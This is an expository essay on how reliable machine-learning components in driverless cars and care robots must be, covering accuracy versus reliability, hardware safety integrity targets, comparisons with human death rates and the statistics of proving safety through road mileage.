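# Reliability requirements for machine learning in driverless cars and care robots

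## Commercially adequate models and safety-critical uses

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build software that recognises pedestrians, a programmer collects many labelled pictures, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers in a general formula until its outputs match the labels. Programmers once had to write explicit rules describing what a pedestrian looks like. The result of machine learning is a statistical model, which predicts from regularities in the data. In cars and robots, the formula is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

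Companies use statistical models to place advertisements, recommend films, filter spam and identify faces in photographs. They also use them in driverless cars, and engineers are building them into robots that help frail people. A driverless car or a lifting robot is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure or kill. Developers fit the models in much the same way for all these uses, but a safety-critical system must fail far less often, and its developer needs far more evidence of its reliability before release.

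Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis based an argument on that difference in *Rebooting AI* (2019). Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who works on commonsense reasoning. Judging their argument requires some knowledge of how developers train and evaluate these models.

### How developers fit and score a model

Take a detector that receives a camera image and reports whether a pedestrian is in it. Its developers start with training data: m images, x₁ to xₘ, each with a correct answer, y₁ to yₘ, which a person has usually supplied. The model is a function h, and h(x) is its output for image x. A loss function L turns the disagreement between output and correct answer into a number, with zero for full agreement. Fitting is the search for the h with the lowest average loss:

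average loss = [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)] / m

A formula with so many adjustable numbers can memorise the training images, so a low average error on them is not enough. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images from the fitting and measure the share that the finished model labels correctly. Most claims that a model is "90% accurate" refer to this share, called the held-out accuracy.

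Held-out accuracy predicts accuracy in use only if the cases that arise in use come from the same probability distribution as the training and test images. If they do, the average over a large sample is close to the true average. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis say that deep learning, the fitting of large neural networks, is often very effective when data are plentiful and future examples resemble past ones, but that a car trained in one city may do badly in another. Engineers call such a mismatch between training data and cases in use "distribution shift".

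A toy example in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) shows that a model can score perfectly on held-out data and still fail on other inputs. A small neural network is trained to return whatever binary number it receives, but every training number ends in 0. The network handles new numbers ending in 0 correctly, so it would score perfectly on a held-out set of such numbers. It fails on numbers ending in 1, returning 0010 for 0011 and 1110 for 1111, because it has learned to output 0 as the last digit.

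Accuracy also combines missed detections, where the detector fails to report a pedestrian, with false alarms, where it reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the score counts as a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, which make a car brake unnecessarily with traffic behind it. A single accuracy figure can hide a very poor balance between the two errors. For example, if pedestrians appear in one image in a hundred, a detector that never reports a pedestrian is 99% accurate.

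A system's error rate depends on the unit of counting. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019) describes a test in which Amazon's face recognition system compared 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and produced 28 matches, all false. That is about two errors per million comparisons, but it means that about one in nineteen members was falsely matched, assuming each match concerned a different person.

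### What an error costs

The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by its cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a photo tagger and a pedestrian detector are each wrong one time in ten, and that every detector error is a missed pedestrian. A wrong tag wastes a few seconds of the user's time, worth, say, one cent. Suppose also that 999 in 1,000 missed pedestrians are unharmed, because a later image reveals them or they step back, and that the other is hit, at a cost to society of $10 million. Each miss then costs $10,000 on average.

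| | Photo tagger | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per case | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Average cost of one error | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| Expected cost per case | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Error rate that would bring the expected cost to $0.001 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |

The tagger's errors cost its users a thousand dollars for every million photographs, which is easily worth paying to avoid sorting them by hand. The detector's errors have the same expected cost for each pedestrian it encounters. Under the gentler assumption that only one miss in 100,000 leads to a collision, the detector's error rate would still have to be 10,000 times lower than the tagger's to match its expected cost. In the book extract in The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus and Davis suggest aiming for a pedestrian detector that is 99.99999% correct. That is also one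 error in ten million, though the match is a coincidence. Their figure is illustrative too, and it has no unit, whereas real targets are set per hour or per mile.

Average accuracy suits advertising partly because mistakes cost little, but also because the company cares about total results, so good guesses make up for bad ones. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that an advertising company can train on billions of data points, test two versions of a model on live users, and compare their average performance over millions of clicks. A driverless car's safe encounters with people, however, do not make up for the harm to someone it hits.

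Varshney and Alemzadeh divide applications into two types. In Type A, errors do serious harm and the data may not represent the conditions of use. This type includes medical robots, autonomous cars, power grids, loan approval and parole decisions. Type B includes advertising, recommendation and spam filtering. The division is less clear than the table in their paper suggests. They set aside the case of a person who sees advertisements for lower-paid jobs because of a biased model, arguing that the harm is delayed and hypothetical, which many people would dispute. The same technique can also fall under both types, depending on its use. Marcus and Davis accept 90% reliability for tagging personal photos, but want far better when the police use the same technique to look for suspects.

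### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is the share of test cases a model answers correctly. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions, according to the international definition that NIST, the US standards institute, adopts in its AI Risk Management Framework. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. That evidence is no longer valid once the developer changes the model. Marcus and Davis make the same point with a joke about a manufacturer that says its engine works 95 percent of the time but doesn't say at what temperatures.

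Two systems with the same accuracy can differ considerably in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) studies software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as managing a database, by running each task several times. It scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averages the scores over all tasks. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, while a system that succeeds in nine runs out of ten on every task scores 0.64. Both are 90% accurate, but an operator can learn which task to avoid only with the first system. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They did not study vehicles, so the result does not transfer directly,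 but it weakens the assumption that reliability improves automatically as accuracy rises.

Safety is different from reliability. A car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless. A lifting robot that applies exactly the force in its specification is reliable, but it can still break a brittle bone if the specification is wrong. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle that was in a crash with a tractor-trailer. The truck was backing up very slowly, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for that situation and could not drive in reverse.

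Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied a general engineering definition of safety to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), and developed it with Homa Alemzadeh later that year. On this definition, safety means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough, so a misplaced advertisement does not count. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, as in the table above. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, which more knowledge could in principle remove. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep this distinction, though they acknowledge that some decision theorists hold that probability can express all uncertainty.

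Minimising average loss deals only with risk. In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, Marcus gives Violante the example of training images that contain no unicycles. A model fitted to those images will still return some output for a unicyclist, but that output depends on the shape of the formula and on whatever the nearest training images happened to be. Neither the training loss nor the held-out accuracy indicates whether it is right. The loss function is also a poor measure of harm, since it measures the distance between output and label and may give the same penalty for overlooking a child as for overlooking a traffic cone. A theorem about averages over very many cases also gives a passenger little assurance about one particular trip.

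### Driverless cars and care robots

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both; at either level, the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself under certain conditions and alerts the driver when they need to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need the driver to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe state on its own; Waymo's driverless taxis work at this level. A Level 5 car, which nobody has built, would drive anywhere a person could.

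The consequences of a model's error depend on the car's level of automation. In a Level 2 car, a missed obstacle is harmless if the driver brakes in time, but drivers do not always pay attention. Cummings attributes deaths in Tesla cars on Autopilot, and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car under human supervision, partly to driver inattention. In a Level 4 car, nobody is there to correct the model.

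Up to Level 4, each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather conditions, speeds and times of day in which its developer intends it to work. The domain supplies the "given conditions" in the definition of reliability. It also supports the assumption behind held-out accuracy, since a car that stays on the mapped streets of one city in mild weather will mostly encounter scenes like those in its training data. But a developer defines the domain by conditions and cannot list every event that may occur under them, so the unicyclist may well appear on a mapped street on a dry afternoon.

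Care robots are a more mixed group. Some lift people from bed to chair, and others, such as motorised walkers and wearable frames, steady people on their feet. Mobile robots fetch and carry, and companion robots talk or respond to touch. A companion robot that misunderstands a sentence is unlikely to hurt anyone, like a photo tagger that mislabels a picture, but a lifting robot that misjudges where a shoulder is could cause injury, as a driverless car could. A care robot's operational design domain covers the rooms it works in and the people it serves, including their weight and frailty. Marcus told Violante that AI has to become trustworthy for the basics, which he named as driverless cars and eldercare robots. He and Davis told InfoQ that self-driving cars were perhaps a decade away and that household robots for the aged were a long-term prospect.

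### The argument of Marcus and Davis

The argument runs through the book, the newspaper article and the interviews, and it comes down to four premises.

1. **Cheap errors make a model commercially adequate.** Marcus and Davis describe the field's usual assumption as "if it works often enough to be useful, then that's good enough", and they have no quarrel with it for personal photographs.
2. **Safety-critical uses need far rarer failures.** "That casual attitude is not appropriate when the stakes are high," they write. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton build it to carry five.
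3. **Testing a statistical model cannot show that its failures are that rare.** "We don't yet have sound tools for validating machine learning," Marcus told The Economist. Developers try a system in a range of circumstances and hope, although a car that manages highways may fail on a crowded street in a snowstorm.
4. **Closing the gap takes verification and causal understanding.** Marcus and Davis want guarantees that a system works within a stated tolerance, such as a maker of aircraft parts has to give; the strictest kind is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. They also want machines with a built-in grasp of "time, space and causality". In their words, "If all you can calculate is statistical correlation, you can't conceptualize harm."

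The requirement for causal understanding is the premise most open to challenge. Marcus predicted that systems without explicit internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", a 2019 language model that lost track of details such as where someone had left the dry cleaning. Later language models answer such questions far better, so GPT-2's errors are weak evidence about the networks in today's cars.

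A reader can accept the case against testing and still reject causal understanding as the remedy. Marcus and Davis name an alternative, which is to keep today's methods and "greatly restrict what the machines are allowed to do". They praise backup brakes and redundant sensors, which protect people without any need for machine understanding. A narrow operational design domain with independent safeguards might be enough for a car, and perhaps for a lifting robot. A machine that reasoned about causes would also fail at some rate, and its developer would still have to show how low that rate was.

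## How rare dangerous failures must be

Engineers who build railway signals, aircraft and car electronics set numerical safety targets, usually a rate of dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Most of these targets cover only hardware, so engineers can't apply them directly to a neural network.

### Targets for hardware

IEC 61508 is a general safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its targets apply to safety functions. A safety function is one particular protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and engineers use a risk analysis to decide which level each function needs. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give these ranges:

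| Level | Function needed only occasionally: chance that it fails when needed | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | one per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | one per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | one per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

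Railway signalling often needs SIL 4, while SIL 3 is the highest level used for machinery. Fleet size matters as well as the level. Suppose a lifting robot needs its backup brake once a year, and the brake fails one time in 100. On average, a single robot's brake would fail once a century, but a fleet of 1,000 would have about ten failures a year.

ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the relevant driving situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (lowest) to D. At level D, dangerous failures from random hardware faults must occur less than once per 100 million hours of operation. At levels B and C the limit is once per 10 million hours, though for B it is only a recommendation. Level A has no numerical target.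 Developers of a Level 4 car can't lower the rating by assuming that a driver will take control.

The best-known aviation target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It applies to large passenger aircraft and covers each failure condition separately, rather than the whole aircraft. Regulators derived it roughly from accident rates. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

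Less serious failures are allowed to happen much more often. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours for a minor failure, such as one that causes passengers some discomfort or adds slightly to the crew's work. Pai calls such a limit a quantitative safety objective.

### Why the figures do not transfer to software

Hardware wears out and breaks down at random times, so a manufacturer can run thousands of identical chips, count how many break, and estimate a failure rate per hour. Software instead fails because of systematic faults, which are design flaws that produce the same failure whenever the triggering situation recurs. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incorrect data from a sensor.

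In a 2005 text that Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces, the IEC acknowledges that developers can generally demonstrate its numerical targets only for random hardware failures. They have to judge software by the methods they used to specify, write and check it. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software whose developers used methods suitable for a SIL 3 function, and nobody has measured its failure rate as below one per 10 million hours. Under ISO 26262, car makers also leave systematic failures out of the hardware calculation and try to prevent them through a strict development process, as Rajaram (2020) explains for the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Aircraft makers do the same, and they develop software more rigorously when its failure would be more severe.

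A neural network that has finished training behaves like other software in this respect. If it misses a pedestrian in a particular image, it will miss the pedestrian every time it receives that image. Pai nevertheless shows how to define a failure probability for it:

probability of failure = sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong

The randomness comes from the inputs the world supplies. Suppose a detector misses every unicyclist and makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is excellent in a city where a car meets a unicyclist once in 10 million hours, but terrible near a circus school where a car might meet one every hundred hours. A hardware failure rate also depends on conditions such as heat and vibration, but engineers can usually list those conditions and test for them. The failure rate of a learned function depends on how often every kind of scene occurs,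 including scenes its developers never thought of.

Pai includes this probability in an aircraft safety calculation, which he acknowledges is not normal aviation practice. This is reasonable because a developer needs a number to aim for, but the number applies only to the operational design domain whose mix of scenes was used to calculate it.

### The human death rate

The obvious comparison for a driverless car is a human driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on the road in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. The count includes everyone who died within 30 days of a crash, including pedestrians and cyclists.

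Newer figures for the first half of 2026 differ by source. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12. The death rate also tends to be lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so the 2025 figure is a better basis for comparison.

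Converting it to a rate per hour requires an average speed. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025), the average driver covered 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes each day in 2024. That is about 31 miles per hour. The survey is based on interviews with about 5,000 people about their previous day's travel.

deaths per hour = 1.10 / 100,000,000 miles × 31 miles per hour ≈ 3.4 / 10,000,000 hours

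This is one death in about 2.9 million hours of driving. As a check, dividing the 39,254 deaths in 2024 by the survey's estimate of 96 billion hours of driving gives about 4.1 deaths per 10 million hours, which is close enough for comparisons in powers of ten.

The ISO 26262 limit for level D hardware is about 34 times lower than this death rate. Such a gap makes sense because a car has many safety functions, each of which can fail, and its electronics are only one source of danger. But if one safety function in every American car failed at the level D limit, there would still be about 960 dangerous failures a year across all cars, given 96 billion hours of driving.

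Death rates in some states also differ widely from the national average. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The national average changes over time too. It was 1.38 in 2021, so a car slightly safer than the average driver then could be more dangerous than the average driver now. A driverless taxi that works only in a city should be compared with human driving on the same streets.

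### From a missed frame to a death

In the book extract in The Economist, Marcus and Davis imagine engineers who think a pedestrian detector would be good enough at 99.9999% correct, and tell them to "be adding a decimal place". To compare these figures with a death rate, one has to choose a unit. Suppose that the percentage applies to single camera frames and that the detector processes 10 frames a second. At 99.9999%, it makes one error per million frames:

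1,000,000 frames / 10 frames per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

With the extra decimal place, the detector makes one error in about 278 hours. Human drivers are involved in one death per 2.9 million hours, and the detector would still make more than 10,000 errors in that time. For frame errors to be as rare as deaths, it would have to be right about 99.999999999% of the time (eleven nines).

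That comparison makes the detector look more dangerous than it is, because hardly any frame errors kill anyone. Some are false alarms, and a missed pedestrian leads to a death only if several other things also go wrong.

The car's tracking software combines detections over time. If the detector has detected a pedestrian in nine consecutive frames but misses them in the tenth, the software can still predict their position. A miss becomes dangerous when it lasts for many frames, or when the detector never picks up the pedestrian.

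**Exposure.** For a failure to be dangerous, the pedestrian has to be in the car's path or about to enter it. Most pedestrians in view of a car's cameras are on the pavement.

Besides cameras, many driverless cars carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These may detect a person the cameras miss, though fog or an unusual posture could make several sensors miss the person at once.

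**Severity.** The pedestrian may step back. If the car hits them, their chance of survival depends mainly on its speed, and also on their age and health.

The expected number of deaths per hour is the number of frame errors per hour multiplied by the probability of each further step from an error to a death. The table applies this to a detector that is 99.9999% accurate, under two sets of assumptions. All the probabilities are invented, and the two cases differ only in how the errors are spread over time.

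| | Mostly isolated errors | Errors often in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frame errors per hour | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Share of errors that begin a run of ten missed frames | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Pedestrian is in the car's path | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Other sensors also miss the pedestrian | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The pedestrian dies | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Deaths per 10 million hours | 0.18 | 18 |
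| Compared with the human rate of 3.4 | about 19 times lower | about 5 times higher |

In the first case, the detector is easily good enough without the extra decimal place. In the second, it brings the death rate down to about half the human rate. Many people would still find that too high, especially since it counts only deaths from missed pedestrians. How the errors are spread changes the death rate by a factor of 100, while the extra decimal place changes it by a factor of 10.

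Long runs of missed detections are a realistic worry because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A detector that misses someone in dark clothing against a dark wall will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later.

Marcus and Davis are right that engineers need a safety margin. In their example, a lift is built to carry ten times its expected load, and the stronger cable directly reduces the danger. Frame accuracy is a poor measure to apply the margin to in a driverless car, because two detectors with the same accuracy can cause very different amounts of harm. It would be better to apply the factor of ten to the whole car's rate of deaths or serious injuries, and then work out what each component has to achieve.

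### Dividing a vehicle's target among its parts

Pai works through such a calculation for an aircraft. The system uses a camera and a neural network to spot "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they are approaching a restricted area. It can also brake, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so losing a warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once per 1,000 flight hours.

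Pai adapts a fault tree from earlier work to divide this limit among the components. A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures would cause a given system failure. For example, the warning could fail because of a hardware fault or because the network misses a sign. The earlier analysis allowed four missed signs per 10,000 flights, assuming four-hour flights. Since an aircraft encounters about two signs per flight, Pai's final target for the learned component is two missed signs per 10,000 encounters.

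The component has a little over a second, or 12 images, to find each sign. That limit depends on the aircraft's top taxiing speed (about 15 metres a second), the distance at which the system must start looking (85 metres), the pilots' reaction time (three seconds), and the braking distance. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

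If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing the sign is:

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit for p slightly lower, at 10%, which gives about 0.5 missed signs per 10,000. On paper, then, a system can miss fewer than one sign in 10,000 even if its network is right in only 90% of images.

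But the misses are not independent, as Pai points out. The images come from one camera moving towards one sign, and the network responds similarly to similar images. In the extreme case where the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Pai defends using the independence assumption to set requirements but rules out using it to show that the system meets them. Developers have to test the finished component on realistic image sequences, against both the target for whole signs and the requirement for single images. The distinction is sound, but it makes the 10% figure only a rough training target, and a network that achieves it may still miss far too many signs. Pai also leaves out false alarms, camera faults and objects that look like the sign, and says that the present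 requirements are too optimistic.

The same method can be applied to a driverless car. Suppose its developers aim for a tenth of the death rate of human drivers and allow a tenth of that for pedestrians the car fails to detect. The limit for these deaths is then 3.4 per billion hours. If a pedestrian is in the car's path once every ten hours, and one missed pedestrian in ten dies, the car may miss about one pedestrian in 3 million. With Pai's rule of 6 images in 12 and independent misses, a detector could meet that target while missing the pedestrian in 4.7% of images.

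That calculation does not justify putting such a car on the road, because nearly all of the car's apparent safety comes from the independence assumption, which is false. The target of one missed pedestrian in 3 million encounters is still useful because it is based on events that can lead to harm. Demonstrating such a low rate is a separate and difficult problem.

### What counts as safe enough

The developers in this example chose a tenth of the human death rate, but there is no engineering reason to prefer that figure to half or a hundredth. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there are several competing standards.

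The simplest requirement is that the car should be safer than the average human driver. By some measures, Waymo's driverless taxis already meet it. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because police are inconsistent about which crashes they deal with. These figures are strong evidence about ordinary crashes, but they don't measure the death rate.

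Streetsblog objects that human driving is too dangerous to serve as a standard, and that public transport passengers die at a far lower rate than drivers. The study also leaves out other dangers of driverless taxis, such as passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles.

Another problem is that the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit, and 11,288 were in crashes linked to speeding. Some deaths belong to both groups. Excluding both groups, with the same mileage, would lower the death rate from 1.19 per 100 million miles to between 0.49 and 0.83. This is a rough guide, since some of those people would have died even if the driver had been sober and slower. Still, a driverless car that barely beat the average could be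 considerably more dangerous than a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit.

A stricter standard, used in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, is therefore that the car should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This excludes drunk drivers from the comparison. It also lets investigators ask whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash, whatever the car's overall record. However, the standard is harder to turn into a number, because nobody keeps separate statistics for careful and competent drivers. A driverless car may also make mistakes that no competent person would, while avoiding many that competent people do make, and it isn't obvious how to weigh these against each other.

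British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", without setting a numerical limit. This means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. For example, suppose a driverless car causes one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the human rate, and drives 200,000 miles in its lifetime. An extra sensor that halved the death rate would prevent 0.0001 deaths per car, worth $1,000 if a death costs society $10 million. If the sensor costs $400, the developer should fit it, even though the car is already much safer than a human driver.

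Marcus and Davis's case for using lidar as well as cameras has this form, because it depends on whether a useful safeguard is available rather than on the car's overall safety record. But the approach needs a good estimate of how many deaths the safeguard would prevent, and for rare failures of a learned component, any estimate may be little more than a guess.

All three standards can conceal who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 80 of people in cars and 20 of pedestrians. Driverless cars replace them and cause 50 deaths of people in cars and 30 of pedestrians. The total has fallen by a fifth, but the danger to pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use a driverless car, has risen by half. Something similar can happen without automation. Potter reports that cyclist deaths in the US rose by 4% in 2025, to 1,148, while total road deaths fell. One answer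 is to set a separate limit for each group, so that a driverless car has to be at least as safe as human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for its passengers.

Supporters of early release reply that waiting for a perfect car also causes deaths. If driverless cars drove a tenth of American miles and had a death rate 20% below the human one, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year, based on the 2025 death toll. Each year of delay would lose that benefit. The resulting deaths would count as much as those caused by faulty cars, though few people would connect them with the delay. Other safety technology involves the same trade-off. In November 2026, NHTSA postponed by two years a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars, which by its own estimate would prevent 362 deaths once fully in force.

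Marcus accepts part of this argument. He told The Economist that driverless cars could eventually save many lives, but that they need the same caution as a new drug until the technology matures. The comparison is fair because drug trials also delay treatments that work, and most people accept the delay because many promising drugs turn out not to work. Early release would save the 730 lives only if the cars really were 20% safer, and if they were 20% more dangerous, it would cause about 730 more deaths a year.

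The lives lost by waiting are a good reason not to demand perfection, but they can't replace evidence that a car is safer, and they don't justify moving risk onto pedestrians. A developer whose car protects its passengers well but detects pedestrians poorly could restrict it to motorways, where it would save some of those lives without endangering people on foot in city streets.

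## What road mileage can and cannot demonstrate

The most direct way to measure how often a driverless car injures or kills someone is to drive it on public roads and count. This works quickly for common events, such as crashes with minor injuries. Deaths are so rare that a fleet may record only a handful in hundreds of millions of miles, and luck then has a large effect on the total.

### How far a car must drive without a failure

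Suppose a car has dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per mile, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The number of failures in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events:

P(k failures) = (λn)ᵏ × e^(−λn) / k!

For zero failures, this reduces to e^(−λn). A developer whose car has driven n miles without a failure can therefore ask which failure rates would make such a good record unlikely. The usual threshold is a probability of 5%:

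e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

n = 3.0 / λ

To show with 95% confidence that a car averages less than one failure per million miles, the developer must drive it 3 million miles without a failure. The 95% means that a car averaging one or more failures per million miles would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe, because that also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

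*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial that the car passes or fails, which gives the same answer at such low rates. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

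A lower confidence level shortens the test but makes it much weaker. According to Kalra and Paddock, car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. Testing the death rate at that level would require only 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

Each death during the test increases the distance a car must drive to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows the required distance for different numbers of deaths.

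| Deaths during the test | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 964 million |

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers will almost certainly be involved in deaths during a long test, so its developer has to show that there were fewer than human drivers would have had. Kalra and Paddock consider a car with a death rate 20% below the human one. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the car about 43. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here about 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is 1.645 standard deviations, which is just enough for 95% confidence. In general, if A is the improvement as a fraction of the human rate λ:

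n = [(1 − A) / λ] × (1.645 / A)²

Because the improvement, A, is squared, halving it more than quadruples the distance. Driving 5 billion miles gives the car only about a 50% chance of passing, since the number of deaths will be above 43 about half the time. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles. If the car is 5% safer rather than 20%, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

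Researchers concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. That conclusion still holds for cars only slightly safer than human drivers. If a car has a fifth of the human death rate, demonstrating that it is safer takes far fewer miles, because a car as deadly as a human driver would be very unlikely to match its record.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

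Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem in the early 1990s. Showing that a system fails catastrophically no more than once per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies of the system 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. Engineers could then test each version to a modest standard and multiply the failure probabilities, but only if the versions failed independently. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and showing that the versions rarely fail together takes as much testing as demonstrating the original target. Pai's calculation for airport signs has the same weakness because it multiplies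 probabilities for nearly identical images.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, t hours without a failure lead to this result:

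P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for a given time without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one, so 1,000 failure-free hours give even odds of another 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must start with confidence equivalent to having already seen about 999,000, and the test adds almost nothing to it.

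These results rule out testing as evidence for the strictest aviation targets, but they are less discouraging for cars. Human drivers are involved in about one death per 2.9 million hours, more than 300 times the rate of one per billion hours. A large fleet can drive enough hours to test a claim about a rate that high.

### What prior evidence can buy

Developers know something about a car from design reviews, simulations and closed-track tests before it drives a mile without a human driver. A Bayesian assessor can include this knowledge in the prior, but a prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend all of those choices. An assessor who chooses the prior's shape for convenience may get most of the final confidence from that choice.

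Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to make only one or two claims they can defend. It uses the least favourable prior that fits those claims. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later applied the method to driverless cars.

Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a larger rate, λ. In the least favourable case, the car's rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and only just above λ if they are wrong. After n miles without a death:

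confidence that the rate is at most λ ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)]

The next table takes λ as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of that.

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times safer | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is safer at all |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
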